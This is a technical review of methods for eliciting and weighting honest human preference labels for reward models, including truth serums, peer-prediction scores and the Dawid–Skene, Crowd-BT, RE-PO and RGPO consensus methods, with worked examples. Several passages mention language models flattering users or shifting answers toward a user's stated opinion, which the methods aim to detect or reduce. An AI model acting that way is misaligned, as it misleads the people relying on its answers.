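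The art study shows that the rule helps most when many raters make the same cautious guess. Expensive works are rare, so professionals who are unsure sensibly guess low, and a vote adds up those low guesses. An average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a \$100,000 work above \$30,000, but the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to place a work above \$30,000 from 50% to about 25%.

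Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to rankings of four items. They asked 720 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about countries' populations, films' earnings and paintings' prices. The workers predicted only the most common answer or the order of popularity, not percentages. Combining these rough predictions with the votes beat conventional voting rules that ignore predictions. All these tests used questions with a correct answer on record, which most response pairs lack.

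### Does the score make people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the truth serum as a payment rule with a questionnaire that asked people which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items, and the top-scoring third won \$25 each. In the second, 117 students judged 60 items, were paid for each item and saw what each answer had earned. Some groups also got a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows the share of items that people said they recognized.

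| Payment | Real items, experiment 1 | Invented items, experiment 1 | Real items, experiment 2 | Invented items, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to answers | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Bonus per recognized item | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

The truth serum thus removed nearly all the exaggeration that the bonus caused. Its scores also identified individual students who exaggerated. Among students paid only by the truth serum in the second experiment, those who claimed to know a larger share of the invented items tended to have lower total information scores (a correlation of −0.60). However, the score did not detect sincere mistakes. More than half of these students claimed to recognize "interjunction", an invented word close to "interjection".

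The score also depends on what everyone else does. When Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people in the first experiment who had only the bonus, claiming to know an invented item scored higher than denying it (0.23 versus 0.08), because so many people exaggerated that false claims were more common than predicted. A habit that spreads among raters faster than they expect could raise their scores in the same way.

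Lehmann objects that most such experiments test the effect of a sentence in the instructions telling participants that truthful answers earn more. Few participants could check this claim, so any payment formula, or none, might have the same effect. In a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, people reported coin flips and dice rolls and could earn more by lying. The statement about honesty reduced lying, while feedback on actual scores added little.

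Weaver and Prelec's third experiment avoids this objection. They told 27 people nothing about honesty or how the payments worked, and showed them only what each answer earned. The participants claimed to recognize invented items less often as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they did so less often than the group in the second experiment that was not paid for honesty. This is evidence that people can learn to answer honestly from the payments alone, but it comes from one small sample, and the payments were based on scores fixed in an earlier experiment.

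Other results are mixed. In a fourth experiment, people paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognize 21% of invented items, compared with 52% among people who had signed an oath to tell the truth. But Lehmann reports that when Baillon and colleagues asked about health, well-being and language knowledge in 2022, people paid according to the truth serum answered no differently from people paid a flat fee. The truth serum group was, however, slightly less likely to keep an answer the researchers had preselected, which may mean they took more care.

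### Matters of taste

Two experiments come closer to preference labels, because they asked people to vote on a donation, a question with no correct answer. Weaver and Prelec found that 44% voted for a \$4 donation to the arts when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. Truth serum payments lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%, which almost eliminated the overstatement. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in 2010. By Lehmann's account, 40% voted to donate real money, 81% voted to donate hypothetically, and 66% did so with the truth serum, which worked no better than warning people about the bias. Still, the score can evidently encourage sincere answers about values.

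The information score gives raters a reason to be honest only if a person's own taste tells her something new about other people's. Research going back to the 1970s finds that it usually does. In a 1977 experiment, students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" gave higher estimates of how many others would do so than students who refused. But suppose that raters have worked together for months and all know that 40% of them like short answers. Everyone predicts 40%, whatever her own taste, so choosing the short answer scores $\ln(0.40/0.40)=0$ and choosing the long one scores $\ln(0.60/0.60)=0$. The information score then gives nobody a reason to be honest or to read carefully.

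If raters disagree about how common a taste is, the score can reward lying. A rater might prefer the short response, think that 30% of her colleagues do too, and expect them to predict 50%. She then expects a score of $\ln(0.30/0.50)=-0.51$ for an honest report and $\ln(0.70/0.50)=0.34$ for choosing the long response. The common-prior assumption excludes this case, but Lehmann notes that survey data often show people with very different priors.

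When raters differ in values, an information score measures how far the group underestimated how common a taste is. In the earlier example, the raters who chose B scored 0.47 because the others had underestimated their number. Those who chose A may have read just as carefully. This doesn't weaken the incentive to answer honestly, since each rater expected her own answer to score best when she gave it, but it is a serious problem if the developer turns the scores into training weights. Weighting each label by its actual share divided by its predicted share would give B's labels a weight of 1.6 and A's a weight of 0.8. B would then hold 57% of the total weight, and the reward model would learn to score B above A, although 60% of raters prefer A. The surprisingly popular rule would discard the majority's preference entirely and record B as the winner.

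Overruling the majority makes sense if the minority has noticed something the majority missed. In the first section's example, response B agrees with an opinion the user voiced, and a shared bias leaves response A with only 48% of the labels. If careful raters see that B is flattery and expect most others to fall for it, the average prediction for A might be 40%, and the surprisingly popular rule would pick A. But the same percentages could arise if raters simply underestimated how many of them like a blunt tone, so the rule suits questions about accuracy much better than questions about style.

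### The cost of a second question and uses with language models

Predicting other people's choices seems to take little time. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, people paid according to the truth serum spent 7 minutes 23 seconds on 72 items, about six seconds for each answer and prediction together. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) compared several ways of asking for votes and predictions, and only the one that combined approval votes with a predicted ranking took participants significantly longer. If a prediction takes five seconds and a careful comparison of two chatbot responses takes 90, the prediction adds about 6% to the labeling time. Weaver and Prelec note that a small random sample of people could supply all the predictions, which would reduce the added time further.

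Repeated labels are much more expensive. In the second experiment, information scores favored the right answers on average when ten people judged each item, the smallest group Weaver and Prelec examined. With ten raters per pair, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would have covered about 6,500 pairs. The robust version needs three raters per pair, so the same number of comparisons would have covered about 21,600. Either way, the developer gives up variety in the training data to get a score.

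Nobody appears to have used the truth serum to pay or weight the people who label preference data for a reward model. The closest work uses language models as the labelers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines the choices of four models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. It estimates from past labels how often one model gives a particular answer when another does, instead of asking the models for predictions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the surprisingly popular rule gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than majority vote does. In a simulation with two possible answers and four labelers who were right 60% to 90% of the time, the rule chose correctly in 79.9% of cases and majority vote in 85.1%.

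This result is consistent with the Philadelphia example, because Ai and colleagues shuffled the answers and assumed that the labelers err independently, which left no shared bias for the predictions to correct. Without such a bias, subtracting the predicted support only discards evidence. Their variant reverses the correction and uses the prediction each labeler would have made if it had chosen differently. On UltraFeedback, the variant agreed with the recorded preference in 73.3% of cases, compared with 72.2% for majority vote. The original rule might work better with human raters, because they can see that a response is long or flattering and account for how that affects other raters.

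Mytsyk and colleagues applied the truth serum to a small language model's own answers. They asked it true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, drew 64 responses to each, and had every response include a prediction of how people would answer. They then trained the model by rewarding responses with high truth serum scores, without any human labels. When the user voiced an opinion, the share of answers that changed fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. On three of the four other models they tried, the share of changed answers barely fell. The robust version, despite its stronger guarantee for small groups, did not significantly reduce that share.

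## Peer scores computed across many comparisons

Miller and colleagues' score requires a known prior, and the Bayesian Truth Serum requires a second question. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer scores to language models, calls the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to practical use. A developer can avoid both requirements if each rater labels several pairs. Labels on different pairs show how often two raters would agree by chance, and the developer can subtract that rate from their rate of agreement on the same pair.

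### Subtracting agreement by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed the first score of this kind in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*. They wanted to stop raters, such as people who check images for adult content or grade fellow students' work online, from profiting by all giving the same answer to every item.

In the simplest version, a rater earns one point if her label on a pair matches a peer's label on the same pair. She loses one point if her label on another pair matches the peer's label on a third pair. She doesn't know who the peer is or which pairs the developer will use for the deduction.

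Suppose the first-listed response is better in 80% of pairs, and the peer is honest and right 90% of the time. The peer then picks the first response in $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=74\%$ of pairs, so a rater who always picks the first response agrees with the peer 74% of the time. An honest rater who is right 80% of the time also agrees with the peer 74% of the time, because both are right on 72% of pairs and both are wrong on 2%. A bonus for agreement would therefore pay these two raters equally.

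However, the honest rater picks the first response in only 68% of pairs. Her label on one pair matches the peer's label on a different pair with probability $0.68\times0.74+0.32\times0.26=0.586$, so her average score is $0.74-0.586=0.15$. The lazy rater matches the peer 74% of the time on both the same pair and different pairs, and so scores zero on average.

| Rater | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on different pairs | Average score |
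|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 74% | 58.6% | 0.15 |
| Honest, right 90% of the time | 82% | 61.5% | 0.20 |

If two honest raters are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and the first response is better in a share $\pi$ of pairs, their average score is $2(2p-1)(2q-1)\pi(1-\pi)$. The score falls toward zero as $\pi$ approaches one, because the first response is then almost always better and the raters' judgments reveal little. If the developer shuffles the responses so that $\pi$ is one half, the honest rater in the example scores 0.24.

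The subtraction also rewards raters for honestly reporting unusual judgments. When the honest rater finds the second response better, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the peer agrees, but the peer picks the second response in only 26% of all pairs. Reporting "second" therefore earns $0.50-0.26=0.24$ on average, and reporting "first" earns $0.50-0.74=-0.24$. The developer doesn't need to know the 26% in advance, because the peer's labels on other pairs reflect it. In the same way, the eBay buyer in the earlier example would gain by reporting her bad experience.

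Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful work and honest reporting form an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more, even if they differ in accuracy. If there is any chance that each item has one honest rater who does better than guessing, this is essentially the only equilibrium. They assume that there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and that careful raters are right at least half the time. Shnayder and colleagues later gave a simpler proof that doesn't assume a correct answer, only a positive correlation between what raters perceive. These results also assume that raters have nothing else to coordinate on. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) shows that if they do, honesty may not be the best-paid equilibrium.

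### Graded answers and determinants

When raters also report how much better a response is, counting only exact matches is no longer safe. If one rater finds response A slightly better, her peer becomes more likely to find it slightly better and also more likely to find it much better. Raters who all gave the same answer in both cases would match more often and earn more. Shnayder and colleagues checked for this problem in 325,523 grades that students in online courses had given one another. The problem was absent only if one student's giving a grade made a peer less likely to give any other grade. That held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five.

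Correlated agreement gives a rater a point when her answer and a peer's answer on the same task are a pair that occurs together more often than chance would predict. It deducts a point when their answers on two different tasks form such a pair. No combination of strategies then scores higher than honesty, and answering without looking at the task always scores lower. But a rater may have no reason to make fine distinctions, because "slightly better" and "much better" get the same score if they tend to occur with the same peer answers. The developer must also know which answers tend to occur together or estimate this from many tasks, in which case the guarantee is only approximate.

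Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removed the need for such estimates. Her score requires two raters and at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four pairs are enough for a binary choice. The developer splits the pairs in half and, for each half, makes a table of how often the two raters gave each combination of answers. The determinant of a two-by-two table is the product of the two counts of agreement minus the product of the two counts of disagreement. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants.

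A rater who always picks the first response leaves a row of zeros in each table, so she scores zero. If she distorts her reports in some other way, she multiplies each expected determinant by a factor between −1 and 1, which shrinks its size unless she always reports the opposite of her true preference. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it scores at least as well as any alternative whatever the other rater does. With three or more raters, a developer can also use the score to identify those with better information.

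The guarantee covers rewards but doesn't account for the effort of rating, and with few pairs the rewards are small. In the example above, the honest rater who is right 80% of the time would earn only 0.024 on average for four pairs, on a scale from −1 to 1.

These guarantees concern a rater's average score. If a company rehires everyone above a cutoff, raters will care instead about their chance of clearing it. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for scores that make honesty the best strategy under any payment rule that rises with the score. They found that no existing peer-prediction mechanism naturally does this without strong assumptions, and designed one, enforced agreement, that does for questions with two answers.

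### Three linked comparisons

Peer scores computed across many tasks rely on the tasks being independent draws from the same source. Comparisons that share a response are not independent. If response X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X will probably beat Z, so labels on two of the pairs help predict the third. In *Carrot and Stick* (2024), Chen and colleagues used this dependence to design a score specifically for comparisons. It requires only one label per rater and one label per pair.

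Their main assumption is strong stochastic transitivity. If raters tend to prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they must prefer X to Z by a wider margin than either:

$$\Pr(X\succ Z)>\max\{\Pr(X\succ Y),\ \Pr(Y\succ Z)\}.$$

The Bradley–Terry model has this property because its score gaps add up. If X beats Y 80% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X beats Z about 90% of the time.

To score a rater, say Ann, the developer needs labels from two others on linked pairs. Ann compares X with Y, Bea compares Z with Y, and Cat compares Z with X. Each label is +1 if the rater prefers the response named first and −1 if she prefers the other. With Ann's label written as $s_i$, Bea's as $s_j$ and Cat's as $s_k$, Ann's payment is

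$$s_i s_j-s_i s_k.$$

Ann gets 2 if her label matches Bea's but not Cat's, −2 if it matches Cat's but not Bea's, and 0 otherwise. If Ann thinks X is better than Y, she should expect Z to do better against Y than against X. Bea is then more likely than Cat to report +1, so Ann does best by reporting +1.

Suppose that each of the three responses beats the one just below it in the true ranking 80% of the time. The best then beats the worst 94% of the time under Bradley–Terry. If every order is equally likely in advance and everyone is honest, Bea's label matches Ann's 62% of the time and Cat's matches Ann's 38% of the time. Ann earns 0.47 on average by being honest, −0.47 by lying and zero by guessing.

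Linking the pairs through a third response weakens the incentive to read carefully. If the developer shifts and rescales the payments to lie between \$0 and \$1, Ann expects 62 cents for honesty and 50 cents for a guess, a difference of 12 cents. If another rater labeled the same pair as Ann and the developer paid \$1 for agreement, she would expect 75 cents for honesty and 50 cents for a guess, a difference of 25 cents.

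### Why honesty pays

Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict equilibrium if strong stochastic transitivity holds and the responses look alike before raters compare them. No equilibrium in which all raters follow the same rule gives raters higher scores than honesty, and the only other one that gives equal scores is for every rater to report the opposite of what she perceives.

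The proof first supposes that X is truly better than Y. If Z is better than both, transitivity implies that it beats Y by a wider margin than it beats X. If Z lies between them, it usually beats Y and loses to X. If Z is worse than both, it loses to Y by a narrower margin than to X. In every case, Z has a better chance against Y than against X. If Y is better than X, the same argument shows that Z has a better chance against X.

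Ann doesn't know the ranking, but her signal is more likely to be right than wrong. On average over all possible rankings, Bea is therefore more likely than Cat to give the label that matches Ann's signal, whichever signal that is. Chen and colleagues call this property uniform dominance. It makes Ann's expected payment positive if she is honest and negative by the same amount if she lies.

If everyone always picks the first-named response, Bea and Cat give the same label, so Ann's bonus and penalty cancel. Random answers also earn zero on average. The proof does not rule out higher-paying equilibria in which raters follow different rules, but these would require complicated coordination.

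Chen and colleagues also show that their payment works as a test of consistency, because when Bea and Cat are honest, Ann maximizes her pay by choosing the label most likely to make all three labels fit a single ranking. They prove that the formula is essentially unique. Any other payment that makes honesty strictly best whenever uniform dominance holds differs from theirs only by a positive scaling factor and an amount that Ann's report cannot affect.

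Ordinary transitivity, which only requires that X usually beats Z if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, is not enough to make honesty the best strategy. In one counterexample, neighbors in the ranking beat each other 90% of the time but the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. Bea would then match an honest Ann 45% of the time and Cat would match her 55% of the time, so Ann would do better to lie. Some response pairs might behave like this, because two drafts that differ by a single error are easy to compare, while two answers in different styles may be hard to compare even if one is much better overall.

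### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on existing data in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women who had taken more than 300 seconds over their rankings. The women were of similar age and regional background, because tastes in a more varied group would violate the assumptions more often. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, calculated her payment, and repeated this 100 times. More than 75% of the women had a positive average payment with their real rankings, compared with about 50% when random labels replaced everyone's rankings. A woman's payment also tended to be lower when random labels replaced only her own.

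A second test applied the same formula to data from the music site Last.fm, which records which artists its users play and who their friends are. Users received a bonus for matching a friend and a penalty for matching a stranger, since friends tend to share tastes. The data cover 1,892 users, 32.3% of whom listened to Lady Gaga, the most popular artist. When the researchers scored whether each user listened to her, over 76% had positive payments and the average payment was 0.37. With random answers, about half had positive payments and the average was close to zero.

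Nobody in either dataset received these payments, so the tests show that real answers would have scored better than random ones, but not whether the payments would make anyone more careful. The sushi comparisons also came from complete rankings, so no woman could contradict herself, though a rater who judges one pair at a time might.

### Requirements for collecting preference data

To use this payment, a developer needs at least three responses to each prompt and labels from three raters. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Chen and colleagues show how to extend any set of comparisons by adding a third response to each pair and collecting labels on all three resulting pairs in both orders. This takes at most six times as many comparisons. A developer who treats a label on "X or Y" as the reverse of a label on "Y or X" needs only three comparisons for each original pair, because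 any two of the labels can then be used to score the third.

The robust truth serum also requires three labels, but all on the same pair. Here each label is on a different pair, so the reward model gets more varied training data for the same money.

Raters must also share one underlying ranking, apart from random error. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for judgments of chatbot quality but not for polarized questions such as politics. In their example, some phone buyers are early adopters who want the newest technology, and others are late adopters who want something cheap and easy to use. An early adopter whose payment depends on two late adopters' answers may gain by misreporting her preferences.

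The effect can be large even if most raters agree. Suppose that 30% of raters rank the three responses in the earlier example in reverse order. If the developer chooses Bea and Cat at random, a rater in this minority has an expected score of −0.19 for honesty and 0.19 for lying. Milder differences have a smaller effect. When Chen and colleagues relaxed their criteria for selecting sushi eaters, real rankings still scored better than random ones.

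Raters also have to see the responses as interchangeable before reading them. If they can tell that one comes from a stronger model, they have a reason to favor it apart from its content.

### Whole rankings and the cost of effort

Some developers already ask raters to rank several responses at once, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, where raters ranked between four and nine per prompt. In their 2026 paper on ordinal agreement, Chen and colleagues propose a simpler score for such rankings. A rater gains a point for each pair of responses that she and a peer put in the same order, and loses a point for each pair they put in opposite orders. If two raters rank four responses and disagree only about the order of the middle two, they agree on five of the six pairs, so each scores 4.

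The proof that honesty is best turns a dishonest ranking into the honest one by swapping neighboring responses one step at a time. Each swap leaves the rater at least as likely to reach any given score. Unlike the 2024 payment, this one allows some raters to be more accurate than others, but at least two people have to judge the same pair.

In simulations with 25 raters, Chen and colleagues made one rater's judgments noisier and measured how much her expected payment fell relative to its random variation. As the number of items grew, the ranking score became more sensitive to this noise than any other method they tested, including their own 2024 payment method. They also tested the ranking score on the sushi data without selecting similar people. Real rankings generally earned more than random ones, though not at every level of pay.

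The 2024 model leaves out the effort of careful reading. Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues accounted for it in *Dwelling on the Negative*, which considers people who rank two objects and differ in accuracy. Their scheme pays people for agreeing with another person and charges them for disagreeing. With suitable amounts, people below a chosen accuracy expect to lose money and turn the job down, while the rest accept it and make an effort. Even if the organizer can already tell who is accurate enough, the scheme would cost two to five times as much without charges. A developer would probably have to deduct the charges from a fixed fee, since few people would accept a job that might leave them owing money.

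*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) proposes Acyclic Peer Agreement, a framework that aims to address both effort and honesty in preference labeling for reward models. The paper also presents a model of raters that uses the same assumptions as reward-model training. It defines three properties that a good mechanism should have: "uninformed equilibrium incompatibility", "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" and "effort competitiveness". Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan "hope to prove" that their framework can satisfy all three, so none of these guarantees is established yet.

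## Weighting raters by agreement with a learned consensus

Consensus weighting has to estimate how far to trust each rater from the labels alone. This is circular, because a developer would need to know which responses were better to judge the raters, but has to work that out from the same raters' labels. The usual solution is to start with a rough guess about each rater's reliability, use it to estimate which responses are better, use those estimates to improve the guess, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

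### Estimating error rates without correct answers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this approach for patient records, which contain errors that nobody can check against a true answer. Their model describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities $\theta_{j,t,l}$ that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when the true answer is $t$. If a share $\pi_t$ of items has true answer $t$, the labels $y_{ij}$ on item $i$ have probability

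$$\sum_t \pi_t\prod_j \theta_{j,t,y_{ij}}.$$

The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm searches for the raters' error rates that make the recorded labels most probable. It first uses Bayes' rule and the current error rates to compute the probability of each possible answer for each item. It then uses those probabilities as fractional counts of how often each rater gave each label for each true answer, and updates the error rates from these counts. The two steps repeat.

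Labels alone can reveal accuracy because accurate raters agree with one another more often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use this in the simplest case, with two possible answers and one accuracy per rater. If two raters are right with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12+2\left(p_a-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_b-\tfrac12\right).$$

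Suppose Ann and Bea agree on 74% of items, Ann and Cat on 66%, and Bea and Cat on 62%. These figures fit accuracies of 90% for Ann, 80% for Bea and 70% for Cat. The only other solution is 10%, 20% and 30%, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance to choose between the two.

The accuracies then determine how much each vote should count. In this simple case, a rater who is right with probability $p$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is 2.20 for Ann and 0.41 for a rater who is right 60% of the time. If two such raters contradict Ann, she is still right with probability 0.80.

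This weighting works well on questions that have a correct answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that Dawid and Skene's method made fewer errors than majority vote on all five datasets they compared, each with known answers. The error rate fell from 24.1% to 11.1% on bird species and from 10.3% to 7.1% on judging whether one sentence implies another. Those two datasets had 39 and 10 labels per item, respectively, far more than preference data usually has.

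Simply rewarding agreement does not work nearly as well. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, describes a rule that starts every rater at a weight of 1, adds 0.1 each time the rater agrees with the weighted vote, subtracts 0.1 each time they disagree, and caps the weight at 2. In a simulation, this rule barely beat majority vote, while Dawid and Skene's method did markedly better. The weight of any rater who agrees more often than not drifts toward the maximum. A rater who agrees 60% of the time averages a weight of about 1.8, and one who agrees 95% of the time averages 2.0. If those figures were their true accuracies, the second rater's vote should count about seven times as much as the first's.

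### Adding rater quality to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method infers each item's answer from the labels on that item. Comparisons contain more information, because a response that beats one rival will probably beat others. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, used this in Crowd-BT, which adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\rho_k$ for rater $k$'s reliability, the probability that her label matches the true preference. If two items have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, she reports the first as better with probability

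$$\rho_k\,\sigma(s_1-s_2)+(1-\rho_k)\,\sigma(s_2-s_1).$$

A reliability of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At a reliability of 0.5, the probability of picking either item is one half regardless of the scores, so the rater's labels don't affect the scores. When one item scores much higher than the other, the rater picks it with probability close to $\rho_k$, so pairs with a clear winner provide the most information about a rater's reliability.

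Crowd-BT alternates between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities. It can stop at a poor solution, so the starting point matters. If raters on average do better than guessing, Chen, Bennett and colleagues recommend starting by treating every rater as fully reliable. Otherwise, they suggest setting the initial reliabilities from a few expert-labeled pairs.

### RE-PO step by step

Crowd-BT needs repeated comparisons of the same items, but each response in a preference dataset may appear only once or twice. RE-PO, introduced by Cao and colleagues in 2025, keeps Crowd-BT's formula but replaces the list of scores with the language model being trained. The model generalizes across pairs, so RE-PO can be used to assess a label even if nobody else labeled that pair. Cao and colleagues apply it to DPO and three similar methods. The same equations would work for a reward model, which also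 uses Bradley–Terry.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the current model gives to the choice recorded in label $i$. The first step computes the confidence $c_i$ that the label is correct:

$$c_i=\frac{p_i\,\rho_k}{p_i\,\rho_k+(1-p_i)(1-\rho_k)}.$$

The second step sets the rater's reliability to the average confidence in her $N_k$ labels,

$$\rho_k\leftarrow\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i c_i,$$

and trains the model on the loss

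$$-\sum_i\big[c_i\log p_i+(1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big].$$

Suppose the model gives one response in every pair a 0.9 probability of being better, and a rater's estimated reliability is 0.8. If she agrees with the model, the confidence in her label is $0.72/(0.72+0.02)=0.97$. If she disagrees, it is $0.08/(0.08+0.18)=0.31$. If she agrees on 70 of 100 pairs, her estimated reliability falls to $0.7\times0.97+0.3\times0.31=0.77$. With the model held fixed, further rounds lower it to 0.76 and then 0.75, where it stays.

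The limit is 0.75 rather than 0.70 because the model allows for honest disagreement. When the model assigns a response a 0.9 probability of being preferred, even a perfectly reliable rater should pick it only 90% of the time. A rater with reliability $\rho$ picks it with probability $0.9\rho+0.1(1-\rho)$, which equals 0.70 when $\rho=0.75$.

The loss pulls the model's probability for the reported choice toward $c_i$, whereas ordinary training pulls it toward 1. The negative gradient with respect to the score gap is $c_i-p_i$, compared with $1-p_i$ in ordinary training. The table shows both gradients for a rater with a reliability of 0.8.

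| Model's probability for the reported choice | Confidence in the label | Pull in ordinary training | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

In ordinary training, the labels that most contradict the model have the largest effect on it. In RE-PO, they have little effect once the model is confident, so the model learns little from careless labels but also little from justified disagreement. Under the loss formula, a label from a rater whose reliability is above one half always moves the model toward that rater's choice, however low the confidence in the label. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' description of the second term of the loss, which they say reverses the direction of training when a label is probably wrong.

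In practice, Cao and colleagues start each rater's reliability at 0.9 and, after each small batch of labels, move it a tenth of the way toward the batch average. When a dataset doesn't identify its raters, as in most of their experiments, they treat all labels as coming from a single rater, so RE-PO weights labels but not people.

### What the recovery theorem assumes

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. In their proof, the log-likelihood of one rater's labels is a strictly concave function of her reliability, so it has a single peak, and the update stops only there. The update also stops at the true reliability, so the true reliability must be the peak.

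The theorem requires unlimited data and a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the true preferences. A developer with such a model would have little need for the labels. The theorem shows that a correct standard would measure raters correctly, but not that RE-PO can find one while still estimating the raters.

Even a modest calibration error distorts the reliability estimates. In the first section's example, a careful rater picks response A 80% of the time, and a rater who flips a coin on every fifth pair picks it 74% of the time. A calibrated model assigns them reliabilities of 1.00 and 0.90. An overconfident model that gives A a probability of 0.9 lowers these to 0.88 and 0.80. An underconfident model that gives A a probability of 0.7 assigns both raters a reliability of 1, so the weights no longer distinguish them.

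Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to trust wrong labels. They start from models that already follow instructions well and report that the estimates stayed stable across the settings they tried.

### RGPO and agreement among reliable raters

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, return to Dawid and Skene's model. Their method, RGPO, needs several labels on each pair. It estimates the raters' reliability before training, without using the language model.

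Each rater gets a three-by-three confusion matrix, because she can choose either response or call a tie. RGPO fits the matrices with the EM algorithm, takes the most probable true answer for each pair, and drops the pair if that answer is a tie. A rater's reliability $q_j$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of her matrix, which are the probabilities that she gives the right label for each true answer.

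RGPO then weights each pair by how far its raters agree. It leaves out votes for a tie and computes the share $P$ of total reliability behind one of the two responses. The measure of agreement is

$$s=1+P\log_2P+(1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which is 1 if the raters are unanimous and 0 if their reliability is evenly split. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is $\frac12\left(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1\right)$, where $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement.

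With $\lambda=1$ and five equally reliable raters, a unanimous vote gives a pair a weight of 0.88, a 4–1 vote 0.64 and a 3–2 vote 0.51. An even split gives a weight of 0.5. No weight can reach 1, so the most trusted pair counts less than twice as much as the most disputed one, whatever $\lambda$ is.

The second step also gives guessers too much weight. A rater who ignores the responses gives each label with a probability that doesn't depend on the truth, so the diagonal of her matrix sums to 1 and her reliability is 1/3. Her vote correctly has no effect on the inferred preference, but in the measure of agreement it counts 42% as much as the vote of a rater with a reliability of 0.8.

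Huang and colleagues say their scores account for the difficulty of the pairs each rater received. The scores do so only in part, because each rater's error rates in the model are the same for every pair. A pair whose inferred preference is evenly split between the two responses pulls a rater's estimated reliability toward one half whichever response she chose, so a rater who receives many close pairs will look less reliable.

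### Independent errors, better-than-chance raters and enough labels

RE-PO's theorem assumes a correct standard. Methods that must infer the standard from the labels need further conditions. The most important is that raters' errors are independent given the true preference. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which uses a similar model to evaluate AI systems, lists correlated biases, shared training and social influence as ways this assumption can fail.

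In a variation on the earlier example, Ann is still right 90% of the time, but Bea and Cat copy their labels from the same chatbot, which is right 70% of the time. Ann agrees with each of them on 66% of items, and they agree with each other on all of them. If the raters' errors are assumed to be independent, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 66% for Ann and 100% for Bea and Cat. Bea and Cat therefore decide every item, and Ann has the lowest weight even though she is the most accurate.

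In RE-PO, an error that most raters share can become the consensus if the model learns it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 pairs set a flattering response against an accurate correction. Most raters always choose the flattery, and a few careful ones always choose the correction. On the other 80 pairs, all raters choose the model's preferred response 90% of the time. If the model has learned to prefer flattery, and gives its preferred response a probability of 0.9 on every pair, then the majority agrees with it on 92 pairs and the careful raters on 72. The estimated reliabilities converge to 1.00 for the majority and 0.78 for the careful raters. The careful raters' labels then count for less even on the 80 ordinary pairs, where they agreed with the model as often as the other raters did.

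These reliabilities change what the model learns. If 70% of raters are swayed toward the flattering but wrong response, ordinary training would give that response a probability of 0.70. With the reliabilities just calculated, RE-PO's likelihood is highest when that probability is about 0.99.

Raters must also be better than chance, though this need not hold for every rater. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three versions of this condition: all raters are at least as good as chance, the raters are at least as good as chance on average, or the developer knows that one particular rater is. A single trusted expert who labels some of the same pairs could therefore settle which of the two solutions is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues require only that raters be better than chance on average within each of three groups. They use the groups to find a good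 starting point for the EM algorithm, which can otherwise stop at a poor solution.

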